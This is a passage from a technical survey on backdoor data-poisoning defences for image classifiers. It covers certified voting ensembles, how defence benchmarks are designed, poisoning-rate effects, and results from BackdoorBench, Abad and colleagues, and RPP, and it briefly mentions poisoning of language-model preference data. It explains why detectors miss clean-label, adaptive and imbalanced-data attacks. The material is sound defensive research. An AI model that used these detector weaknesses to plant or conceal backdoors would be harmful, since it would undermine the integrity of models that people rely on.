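| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

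On CIFAR-10, each of the 50 classifiers trains on only about 1,000 images. The ensemble is 70% accurate, more than 20 percentage points below the single ResNets in earlier experiments, although part of this gap may come from the older network design that Levine and Feizi used. More classifiers would allow larger certificates if they remained accurate, but classifiers with smaller training sets disagree more often. Accuracy falls most on rare features, since at most five classifiers train on a kind of bird that appears in five images, and the others can outvote them.

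A certificate for nine changes would cover the three images with a large patch that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed for a half-effective backdoor, provided the attacker inserts them. It would not cover the 50 to 500 poisoned images used in many of the other attacks described here. Wang and Feizi (2023) also point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificate guarantees only that poison cannot change the answer for a triggered input. That answer may already be wrong without poison, as with a natural trigger.

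Wang and Feizi trained many classifiers quickly by making each network narrower as the number of parts grew. Training 16 of them on a low-resolution ImageNet took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide network. But classifying the validation images took six to eight times as long, and a vote among 16 classifiers can never certify more than eight changes.

Guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 classifiers, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees with far fewer parts by also calculating how many changed labels each classifier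 can withstand, though its exact method applies only to sufficiently wide networks. Neither result covers an attacker who adds a trigger to the images. For attacks that alter the examples themselves, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by letting the classifiers' training sets overlap in a controlled way.

Voting can also protect against more poisoning than its guarantee covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the approach to language models and tests it with 10% of the preference data poisoned, far more than a vote among 20 models is guaranteed to withstand. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, voting reduced its success rate from 47.0% to 1.9%.

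## How is a comparison of defences set up?

Every detector assumes something about the attack or the data, so its score depends on whether the test meets that assumption. Testing only on dirty-label attacks with a fixed patch, for example, favours methods that look for a mislabelled group with a common shift in its activations. The dataset, the network, the amount of poison and the settings can each change the ranking too.

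### Attacks that differ in kind

Wu and colleagues sort the 20 attacks in BackdoorBench by what the attacker controls, how the trigger looks and how the attacker chooses the labels.

| Distinction | Why it matters for detection |
|---|---|
| Visible or invisible trigger | A person looking through flagged images can spot a yellow square but not a slight warp |
| One fixed trigger or a different one for each input | A fixed trigger tends to shift all poisoned activations in the same direction, which spectral signatures relies on |
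| Dirty-label or clean-label | Exclusionary reclassification recognises poison by its wrong labels |
| One target class or many | SCAn and SCR look for a class that stands out from the others |

An attack that is hard to see in the image may still be easy to find in the activations. Abad and colleagues give WaNet as an example, and they consider Adap-Blend noticeable in the image but hard to find in the activations. They recommend choosing attacks that hide in different places over adding more attacks of the same type. But researchers don't always agree on where an attack hides. Wu and colleagues, for example, list Adap-Blend's trigger as invisible. Measuring how much the trigger changes each image would help settle such cases.

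In eight of the 20 attacks in BackdoorBench, including WaNet and Input-Aware, the attacker controls the training as well as the data. Someone who filters a dataset faces an attacker who only supplies data. A test of filters must therefore take only the poisoned examples from these eight attacks, and those examples may be less effective without the attacker's control of training.

Some attacks mix dirty and clean labels. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) give triggered images from chosen source classes the target label and, as in TaCT, add triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. This made the attack considerably harder to detect by inspecting the finished model.

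Finally, each attack has to work when there is no defence. In tests by Abad and colleagues, the AdvDoor attack had a success rate of at most 0.07% on undefended ImageNet models, so any defence would have appeared to stop it.

### What does 1% poison mean?

A dirty-label attack with one target class gives every poisoned example that class's label, so the poisoned share of that class is much larger than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

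The table applies the conversion formula given earlier to the five rates that Wu and colleagues use. ImageNet-1K is the ImageNet collection described above.

| Share of the dataset poisoned | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Tiny ImageNet (200) | ImageNet-1K (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 50.1% | 83.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 66.9% | 91.0% |
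| 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% | 91.3% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 99.1% |

Poisoned samples make up half of the target class when they are $1/(C+1)$ of the whole dataset, where $C$ is the number of classes. This is about 9% for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.1% for ImageNet-1K.

This is why a rule that removes the smaller cluster fails on datasets with many classes. If 1% of ImageNet-1K is poisoned, the target class contains about 13,000 poisoned images and 1,300 clean ones. The rule then deletes the clean images and keeps the poisoned ones, even if the clustering separates the two groups perfectly.

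If a detector does worse on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10 at the same dataset-wide rate, the cause could thus be the larger and more varied images or the fact that most of the target class is poisoned. To keep the poison at 9% of the target class, an experimenter would have to poison only about 0.01% of ImageNet-1K, or some 130 images, compared with 500 images on CIFAR-10 and about 50 on CIFAR-100. An experimenter cannot hold the dataset-wide rate, the within-class rate and the number of poisoned images all constant across these datasets, so a paper should report all three.

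Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) object to percentages for another reason. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, they found that an attack's success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the poisoned percentage stays the same. Attacks in two papers may therefore differ greatly in strength even if both poison 1% of the training data.

A clean-label attack on one class can only alter images already in that class. Each CIFAR-10 class is 10% of the training set, so a 5% poisoning rate alters half of the target class and a 10% rate alters all of it. This may explain a result that Wu and colleagues report for a clean-label attack. The backdoored network correctly classified 99% of a sample of clean training images at 5%, but only 92% at 10%. If the attack had one target class, the network at 10% was trained on no images of that class without the trigger, and misclassifying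 most of the class's clean images would account for a drop of about seven points. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that a high poisoning rate makes a network fit clean data less well.

The same attack shows why a defence needs testing at more than one poisoning rate. In an earlier version of their study, Wu and colleagues found that the 500 images isolated by anti-backdoor learning were all clean at a 5% poisoning rate and all poisoned at 10%.

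The number of target classes also matters, because an attacker can concentrate the poison in one class or spread it over all of them. On CIFAR-100, a 1% poisoning rate can therefore mean that poison makes up 50% of a single target class or 1% of every class.

### Networks, training and clean data

Wu and colleagues use ResNet-18, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Several defences cannot run on all four networks because they read values stored by batch normalisation layers, which some networks lack. A comparison should report these cases as missing rather than leave them out of an average without comment.

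The training procedure can matter as much as the network. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced several attacks in their original settings, then changed one thing at a time. The attack from *Poison Frogs!* originally succeeded in 92% of trials. The convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target's activations with those of several poisoned images, succeeded in 88%. Data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images, reduced these rates to 51% and 19%. A third attack fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead of an older network. A defence tested only with augmentation might get credit for stopping attacks that the augmentation had already weakened.

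They also found that some attacks described as clean-label produced visibly damaged pictures, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable. Their benchmark limits every change to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, so that all attackers face the same restriction.

A comparison also needs a run without any attack, to measure how much harm needless filtering does, as in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Yang, Miller and Kesidis note that some classes are naturally so easy to tell from the others that they look like attack targets even in a clean model. A test with only poisoned datasets may miss these false alarms, because there is always a real target to find.

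### Why detection and outcome scores can disagree

Detection scores (TPR and FPR) and outcome scores (clean accuracy and ASR after retraining) can rank defences differently. Suppose two detectors face ten attacks with 500 poisoned images each. Detector A catches 90% of the poison every time. Detector B catches all of it in nine attacks and none in the tenth. Both have an average TPR of 90%, but their outcomes differ:

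| If 50 surviving images are | Backdoors left by A | Backdoors left by B |
|---|---|---|
| too few for a backdoor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| enough for a backdoor | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Which detector is better depends on the attacks, so the average true positive rate is not enough to choose between them. The false positive rate is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't show how much the removals reduce accuracy. In the test on clean data, activation clustering removed fewer images than STRIP but lowered accuracy more.

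Outcome scores depend on the final model and on chance in its training, and they can hide a poor detector if the poison it misses happens to be harmless. But they are the only way to compare a filter with a method such as anti-backdoor learning, which produces a model instead of a cleaned dataset. Some researchers avoid ASR when evaluating filters. In *Q-Detection* (2025), each method selects 4,000 supposedly clean images from GTSRB, about a tenth of the dataset, and the main score is a normalised share of poison among them. This score makes different attacks easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether the remaining poison is enough to implant a backdoor.

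Wu and colleagues also report *robust accuracy*, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. A defence can reduce the ASR to zero without restoring the correct labels, for example if the model now labels a stop sign with a sticker as a warning sign. They found that the sum of ASR and robust accuracy fell further below 100% on datasets with more classes, and concluded that the correct label is harder to recover on those datasets. Part of the gap arises because a ResNet-18 trained on clean Tiny ImageNet data classifies only 57.8% of ordinary test images correctly, so no defence could be expected to do much better on triggered ones.

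To rank defences by one number, they use the *defence effectiveness rate*, which combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}})+1}{2}.$$

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, and one that reduces the ASR from 100% to zero without lowering accuracy has a DER of 1. But a defence can score above 0.5 even if it destroys the model's accuracy. For example, if a backdoored ResNet-18 with normal accuracy and an ASR of 100% is replaced by a network that guesses at random, the DER is 0.53 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on Tiny ImageNet. The score is higher on Tiny ImageNet because the original model was less accurate there. The highest possible DER also depends on the attack, so if the initial ASR is 60%, the DER can be at most 0.8. A combined score is therefore useful only alongside the accuracy and ASR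 used to calculate it.

### Repeated runs

In each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly chose one of ten trained networks, a target image, and the images to alter. They averaged the results of 100 trials. Each trial either succeeds or fails, so a success rate of 92% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.92\times0.08/100}$, or 2.7 percentage points. The difference between the 92% and 88% above could easily be due to chance.

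Measuring the attack success rate on 9,000 test images gives a precise figure for one trained network, but another run of the same defence may give a different one. An average of 33% over three runs could mean that the backdoor worked on about a third of the images in every run, or that it worked on none of them in two runs and all of them in the third. Papers should therefore report the spread across runs as well as the average.

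Each run should use a new random selection of images to poison, as well as repeat the training. Wu and colleagues note that an attack's success often varies a lot between runs because the attacker picks these images at random. In their tests, the way of choosing them mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%. Comparisons at low rates therefore need more runs.

### Tuning and running time

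Some defences work well only within a narrow range of settings. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each of several defences and found that methods which prune neurons were especially sensitive to the change. A researcher who tunes a new defence carefully but runs older ones with default settings will probably overstate the improvement.

Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every method, including the new one, or putting the same effort into tuning each. But the designers of a defence usually choose its default settings on particular datasets and attacks, so a comparison on those datasets favours that defence. It would be fairer to tune every method on one group of attacks and test it on another.

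Experimenters can also help a defence by giving it information about the attack. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, for example, need an estimate of the number of poisoned examples. If the experimenter supplies the true number, the test shows how well the method ranks examples, but a real defender, who would have to estimate it, would do worse. A bad guess may make a good ranking appear useless. Either choice can be reasonable, as long as the paper makes clear which one was used.

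Abad and colleagues recommend reporting each defence's running time next to that of ordinary training on the same hardware. For a filter, this should include the time to train the first model, run the detector and train the final model, because a detector that runs in three minutes may depend on a first model that takes hours to train.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it. A fixed collection of attacks cannot test a new defence against an adaptive attacker, because nobody designed those attacks to get past it. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) criticise earlier evaluations for assuming that attackers would not respond to defences.

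The people who propose a defence usually design the adaptive attack too, and they have little reason to make it succeed. If the attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may have been weak. The paper should therefore state what the attacker knew, which part of the defence the attack was meant to defeat, and whether the backdoor still worked without the defence. The last detail matters because we can learn little about a detector from an attack that evades it completely but no longer implants a backdoor.

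### Shared benchmarks and toolkits

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the same code and data. Four toolkits cover backdoors in image classifiers. The figures for backdoor-toolbox and BackdoorBox come from Mercier, Smolin and Sihlovec (2023), who compared toolkits when presenting their own.

| Toolkit | Attacks | Defences | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | 20 | 32 | 2025 |
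| TrojanZoo | 8 | 14 | 2022 |
| backdoor-toolbox | 13 | 10 | 2023 |
| BackdoorBox | 12 | 7 | 2023 |

BackdoorBench is the largest benchmark. It has grown since Mercier and colleagues counted 8 attacks and 9 defences, and its main experiments test 12 attacks against 16 defences. These experiments all use the same four datasets, four networks, five poisoning rates and basic training procedure. All combinations would make 15,360 tests, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492 in the 2025 journal version. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a clean-label attack on one class cannot poison 10% of CIFAR-100.

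Users can download the poisoned datasets and backdoored models to test a new detector on the same examples, and a public leaderboard shows the results. In November 2025, however, the BackdoorBench repository listed only 16 attacks. The four missing ones include TaCT and Adap-Blend, which are among the most useful for testing detectors that rely on latent separability.

Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo for a somewhat different problem, in which the attacker supplies a finished model that the victim then adapts. It includes activation clustering and spectral signatures, but most of its attacks alter the model as well as the data. Its strength is its range of measurements, six for attacks and ten for defences, all using common definitions of the trigger. Users can also add and test their own attacks, including adaptive ones. This was not possible in TrojAI, a contest with more than 10,000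 models, because the organisers fixed the attacks and kept them secret.

BackdoorBox and backdoor-toolbox are collections of code and leave more of the experimental design to the user. BackdoorBox gives attacks and defences a common interface and lets users supply their own datasets, so two papers that use it may still have run different tests. An entry in Ecosyste.ms' *Topic* listing of repositories on backdoor attacks suggests that its developers still maintained BackdoorBox in spring 2025.

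For poisoning without triggers, the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues fixes how much an attacker can change each image and uses modern networks. It covers training from scratch and *transfer learning*, in which the victim adapts an existing network that the attacker may or may not know. It measures attacks rather than defences, but it would at least let researchers test defences against attacks of known strength. *BackdoorLLM* is a similar benchmark for language models, with eight attack strategies and seven defences.

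### What 183 defence papers report

Abad and colleagues examined how researchers tested defences in 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security between 2018 and 2025. A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of network, one to five attacks, and five or six other defences for comparison.

Over 73% of the papers evaluated their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three datasets. Small datasets also remain common in attack research. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, uses only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images.

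*BadNets* and Blend were the most common attacks, and the five most common all dated from 2021 or earlier. The defences that authors most often chose for comparison were also from 2021 or earlier. A new method can therefore appear to be an advance even though no one has compared it with its strongest recent competitors.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This is more than Abad and colleagues suggest in the survey's introduction, where they write that such tests almost never happen. But the figure doesn't show how strong the attacks were.

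About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Some of these papers propose detectors that do not produce a new model, so the two measures may not apply to them. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time, and nine measured how stealthy the attacks were. Most did not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack, although doing so has become more common.

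The survey leaves out journals and smaller conferences, and most of the defences in it work on models that have already been trained. Its percentages therefore describe backdoor defence research in general better than they describe research on data filters.

Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their code, which about 80% already do, and choose datasets, networks and attacks for variety rather than number. They would keep simple attacks in the tests, because a defence that stops a sophisticated attack may still fail against a plain patch. They also ask researchers to tune on several datasets, repeat their runs and report results without an attack. Because no research team can rerun every earlier defence, they propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report. The BackdoorBench leaderboard could be a starting point, although it would need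 the newer attacks and larger datasets that most papers lack.

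## What have large comparisons found?

Most of the test results so far come from researchers presenting their own detector. Abad and colleagues, who had no detector of their own to promote, surveyed the literature and ran 15 existing defences (16 by the count in their abstract) against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and poisoned 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the dataset. This gave them 2,798 successful runs. They kept every defence at the default settings in its published code.

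### Results on CIFAR-100

Spectral signatures, incompatibility clustering (the method of Jin and colleagues) and Meta-Sift select training data, while most of the other defences change the training or repair a finished model. The table compares these three with some of the more successful alternatives. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, NAD repairs a finished model using clean data, and PDB plants the defender's own backdoor during training. All figures are averages over networks and attacks.

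| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 20% poison | ASR at 0.5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% | ASR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 46.5% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2% | 63.9% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 48.4% | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
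| NAD | 68.3% | 62.1% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 60.5% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |

Without an attack or a defence, the four networks had an average accuracy of 79.9%, so spectral signatures lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points when there was no poisoned data to remove. In tests by Qi and colleagues on clean CIFAR-10 data, the loss was less than three points. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so it has fewer similar images to make up for the discarded ones.

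The results for the two filters in the top rows get steadily worse as the poisoning rate rises, but the attacks also get stronger. The appendix gives the ASR without a defence only as an average over all poisoning rates, so these figures can't separate the two effects. Without a defence, BadNets and AdvDoor, which uses an optimised pattern as its trigger, succeeded more than 95% of the time on every network. WaNet succeeded 34% to 48% of the time, and Blend 37% to 51% on the convolutional networks but 99% on the vision transformer. The average over all five attacks and four networks is about 74%.

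Averaged over the four poisoning rates, the ASR was 70% after spectral signatures and 74% after incompatibility clustering, so neither filter achieved much. At poisoning rates of 5% and 20%, these two very different methods gave results within half a percentage point of each other, most likely because the results mainly reflect the strength of the attacks. The lower ASR after spectral signatures at 0.5% suggests that this method removed some poison at that rate.

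The mix of attacks also changes with the poisoning rate. Narcissus, the only clean-label attack in the study, cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% presumably cover only the other four.

### Poisoned majorities or poor settings?

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably led them to underestimate several defences. However, better settings could not have helped spectral signatures much on CIFAR-100 at the higher poisoning rates. By the conversion described earlier, the poisoned samples in a dirty-label attack with one target class make up 33% of that class at a rate of 0.5%, 50% at 1%, 84% at 5% and 96% at 20%.

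The effect on the outlier scores is easy to calculate. Let $\beta$ be the poisoned share of the class and $g$ the distance between the poisoned and clean means. The mean of the whole class then lies $\beta g$ from the clean mean and $(1-\beta)g$ from the poisoned one. If we ignore the spread within each group, the ratio of a poisoned image's score to a clean image's score is

$$\left(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

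Poisoned images score about four times as high as clean ones when 0.5% of the dataset is poisoned. The scores are equal at 1%, and at 5% the clean images score about 28 times as high as the poisoned ones. At that level the method removes the clean images first, and a larger gap between the groups does not change this. Correctly estimating the amount of poison would not help, because the class contains 2,500 poisoned images and about 475 clean ones, and the usual quota of 1.5 times the number of poisoned images is larger than the whole class.

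So three of the four rates fall outside the conditions Tran and colleagues designed the method for. Incompatibility clustering has a similar weakness, because it relies on clean data winning a vote. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the attacker poisoned at most 20% of one source class. On CIFAR-10, that is 1,000 images, or about 17% of the target class. A 20% rate on CIFAR-100 means 10,000 poisoned images.

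On clean CIFAR-100 data, five of the 13 defences with reported results had an average accuracy below 45%, and one, AIBD, reached only 3.6%. Poisoned majorities cannot explain these losses, so the cause must be the settings, the code or a mismatch between the defence and the networks. Any developer who tested such a model on held-out images would notice the problem and try other settings, so the comparison probably understates the accuracy that a careful user could achieve. Its ASR results are more realistic, because a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the ASR and adjust the settings to lower it.

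Testing a defence only on clean data can miss large losses in accuracy under attack. Without an attack, anti-backdoor learning had an accuracy of 79.9%, the same as with no defence, but this fell to 53.1% at a poisoning rate of 5% and to 17.9% at 20%.

### ImageNet-1K

On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift kept accuracy high and the ASR near zero. Its average accuracy was about 71% at every poisoning rate, and the ASR rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%. After filtering with spectral signatures, accuracy was between 14% and 16% and the ASR between 84% and 98% at the three poisoning rates that had results.

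Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet is surprising, because the method had ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 and assumes that poisoned images are a minority. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even a poisoning rate of 0.5% means that 83% of the target class is poisoned. Pretraining may explain the result. Meta-Sift selects a small clean subset, and a network trained from scratch on so few images would do badly on CIFAR-100. But a network pretrained on ImageNet would keep its accuracy there and have little opportunity to learn a backdoor during brief further training. Abad and colleagues probably used pretrained weights for at least some networks, because their undefended vision transformer reached 91% on CIFAR-100, which is hard to do without pretraining. If this explanation is right, the result doesn't show that Meta-Sift can find clean images in a mostly poisoned class.

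Some of the other ImageNet figures can mislead if read on their own. After NAD, average accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, while the ASR was 42.9% at one poisoning rate and 50% at the others. A collapsed network that predicts the same class for every image has an ASR of 100% if that class is the target and zero otherwise. Three of seven such networks predicting the target class would give an average of 42.9%. The ASR therefore can't be used to tell whether NAD removed the backdoor.

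The same problem affects a measure that Abad and colleagues propose of how consistent a defence is. It is the mean absolute difference between the ASR on each dataset and the average over all datasets. Trap and Replace, PDB and I-BAU (which repairs a model by unlearning adversarial examples) scored as the most consistent. But on ImageNet-1K, accuracy was only about 15% after Trap and Replace and about 2% or less after I-BAU, and PDB produced no results.

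### Repeated runs and running time

To measure the effect of chance, Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets, with a ResNet-18 and 0.5% of CIFAR-100 poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. At this poisoning rate, some defences may leave close to the minimum amount of poison needed to implant a backdoor, so small differences in which images survive could determine whether the attack works.

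The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, averaging about an hour and a half each. Incompatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB did not always finish within ten hours, and none of the three has results in the ImageNet comparison by poisoning rate. Some other ImageNet runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The averages include only runs that finished, so those for two defences in the same table may cover different attacks and networks.

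Spectral signatures took about as long on clean data as on poisoned data. Other defences took noticeably more or less time when there was no backdoor, so a developer who measures running time only on poisoned data may misjudge how long a defence takes in everyday use.

### BackdoorBench

The latest version of BackdoorBench, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2025, is based on the same tests as their 2024 preprint. Its most detailed results on poisoning rates are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For activation clustering, spectral signatures and three other defences that filter examples, the attack success rate after the defence mostly rose with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that a filter is likely to miss more poisoned examples when there are more to find.

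That is plausible, but the ASR rose in the same way without a defence, so part of the trend again comes from the attacks. The poisoned share of the target class may matter too, since more than half of that class is poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10%.

By contrast, with four defences that fine-tune a model on clean data, including NAD, the ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In the table above, NAD and PDB also have a lower ASR on CIFAR-100 at poisoning rates of 5% and 20% than at 1%. A high poisoning rate can thus make a backdoor easier to remove by repairing the model, but harder to filter out.

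Wu and colleagues also compared attacks and datasets at a poisoning rate of 5%. Most defences worked well against BadNets but much less well against Blend, even though both attacks date from 2017. Nearly all defences did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. Filters may again have done worse because poisoned images outnumber clean ones in the target class.

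### Measuring stability under noise

The tests described so far mostly use classes of equal size. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, examined what happens when one class is much larger than the others, as healthy patients often are in medical data. They compared 12 existing defences with a new detector, RPP, which stands for randomised probability perturbation. The defender trains a first model on the untrusted data, adds random noise to each image $J = 3$ times, and measures how much the predictions change:

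$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\big|p_k(x)-p_k(x+\epsilon_j)\big|.$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $\epsilon_j$ is the noise. A trigger usually still works when the image is noisy, so poisoned images should have low scores. To set the threshold, the defender scores 100 trusted images and flags every training image whose score is no higher than the sixth-lowest trusted score. The chance of flagging a clean image is then 6/101, or about 6%, if that image and the trusted ones are random draws from the same source.

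On balanced CIFAR-10 data, however, the false positive rate was above 6% for seven of the ten attacks and reached 19.6% for Narcissus. It stayed within the limit when Lin and colleagues measured it on held-out clean images instead. The difference probably arises because the first model was trained on the images under inspection but not on the trusted ones. Its predictions are likely to be more confident for images it was trained on, so they change less under noise and more of those images fall below the threshold.

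RPP also comes with a certificate, which is meant to guarantee detection whenever the trigger is large enough. The size of a trigger is the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ of the change it makes to the image, and the stated condition is

$$\|\delta\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $p$ is the probability of the target class for the image with the trigger. The upper limit on that image's score is $\zeta$, which the algorithm sets to the detection threshold, and $q$ is an upper limit on the probability that the model assigns the noisy image without the trigger to the target class. But the printed proof derives the implication in the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues start from a score of at most $\zeta$, which means that RPP has detected the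 image, and derive that the trigger must be at least this large. This shows that RPP cannot detect smaller triggers, but not that it detects every larger one, so the evidence for RPP is experimental. A defender also could not check the condition without knowing the trigger.

### When one class is much larger

Lin and colleagues created unbalanced data by keeping one class large and shrinking the other nine equally. At an imbalance of 200, the large CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and each of the others has 25. The attacker adds a trigger to images from the small classes and labels them as the large class.

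Class imbalance makes attacks easier because a network trained on imbalanced data already tends to predict the large class. On MNIST, with 0.3% of the dataset poisoned and a trigger of size 4, the attack success rate was 39% when the classes were balanced and 99.5% at an imbalance of 200.

The next table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that five detectors caught. The last two columns are averages over all ten attacks, each of which had an ASR above 90% before filtering.

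| Detector | BadNets, balanced | Imbalance 2 | Imbalance 10 | Imbalance 100 | Imbalance 200 | Ten attacks, balanced | Ten attacks, imbalance 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 55.6% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 0.1% | 65% | 5% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 0.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Confusion training | 93.9% | 75.1% | 68.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83% | 0% |
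| IBD-PSC | 99.4% | 95.3% | 91.2% | 85.4% | 51.7% | 91% | 43% |
| RPP | 98.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 83.3% | 95% | 59% |

Even on balanced data, a detector that does well against one attack can miss most of the poison from another. Spectral signatures caught 93.1% of the BadNets poison but only 12.1% of the Narcissus poison. Activation clustering caught 9.3% of the Narcissus poison, and confusion training caught 22.1%. ASSET, IBD-PSC and RPP each caught more than 90% of the Narcissus poison, but IBD-PSC and RPP also flagged about a fifth to a quarter of the clean images.

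Lin and colleagues attribute the drop under imbalance to the detectors' reliance on statistics of whole classes or of the whole dataset, which become unreliable when one class dominates and the others contain few examples. Confusion training is meant to flag images whose labels the network still predicts after it has lost the ordinary features. It fails because a network that assigns almost everything to the large class also predicts the labels of that class's clean images. SCALE-UP checks whether predictions stay the same when all pixel values are multiplied. Predictions for clean images also stay the same when the network favours one class, and SCALE-UP's false positive rate for BadNets rose from 19.3% on balanced data to 54.1% at an imbalance of 200.

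Another, simpler reason is that shrinking nine classes makes the whole dataset smaller, so a fixed poisoning rate gives fewer poisoned images. Several of the paper's other tests poison 0.3% of the data. If the comparison used the same rate, there were 150 poisoned images in the balanced dataset but only 16 at an imbalance of 200. The poisoned share of the target class would fall from about 3% to 0.3%, and the lemma for spectral signatures would require a distance between means of about 43 standard deviations instead of 14. 2-means clustering is also unlikely to isolate 16 images among more than 5,000.

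The results therefore do not separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having very little poison. A test with 16 poisoned images in a balanced dataset would help separate them, although some attacks would probably fail with so few. Imbalance is dangerous for defenders because it lets an attacker succeed with too little poison for most detectors to find.

RPP examines each image separately, which explains why it held up better. But at an imbalance of 200, it flagged 14.3% of the clean images in the BadNets test. With 16 poisoned images, removing every flagged image would discard about 13 of them and roughly 745 clean ones. Classes with only 25 images have few to spare. The comparison covers only detection, so it doesn't show how much removing the flagged images would reduce accuracy or whether the missed poisoned images could still implant a backdoor.

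Lin and colleagues also tested RPP on ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs whose classes naturally differ in size. RPP caught between 75% and 87% of the poison in six attacks, with a false positive rate of 11% to 24%. Against an attacker who used a very small trigger and poisoned 10% of the dataset to compensate, RPP caught 99.7% of the poison in balanced CIFAR-10 data but 46.5% at an imbalance of 200.

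Certified defences also did worse on imbalanced data. The certified accuracy of Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's voting method, fell from 56.2% on balanced data to 14.8% at an imbalance of 200. When a class has only 25 images, splitting them among 50 classifiers leaves at least half of the classifiers with no example of it.

RPP needs one ordinary training run and then several predictions for each image. On CIFAR-10, training took just under ten minutes on one graphics card. Inspecting all 50,000 images takes about another 13 minutes at the reported 0.016 seconds per image.

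### Where the studies agree and disagree

Tran and colleagues' results suggested that a detector works better once the first model has learned the backdoor well. Lin and colleagues tested this directly by stopping the first model early. On balanced data, RPP caught 88% of the BadNets poison after 20 epochs and 98.5% after 100, while the attack success rate rose from 83% to 99%.

Studies also agree that methods based on a shared shift in the activations often miss clean-label attacks such as Narcissus. For some detectors, their results are also numerically close. Gao and colleagues, who designed Telltale, and Lin and colleagues both found that on CIFAR-10, ASSET catches slightly more than 90% of the Narcissus poison and confusion training catches less than a quarter. The average for confusion training on balanced CIFAR-10 data, 83%, is close to the 80% that Yang and colleagues measured with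 a different set of attacks when they tested SCR.

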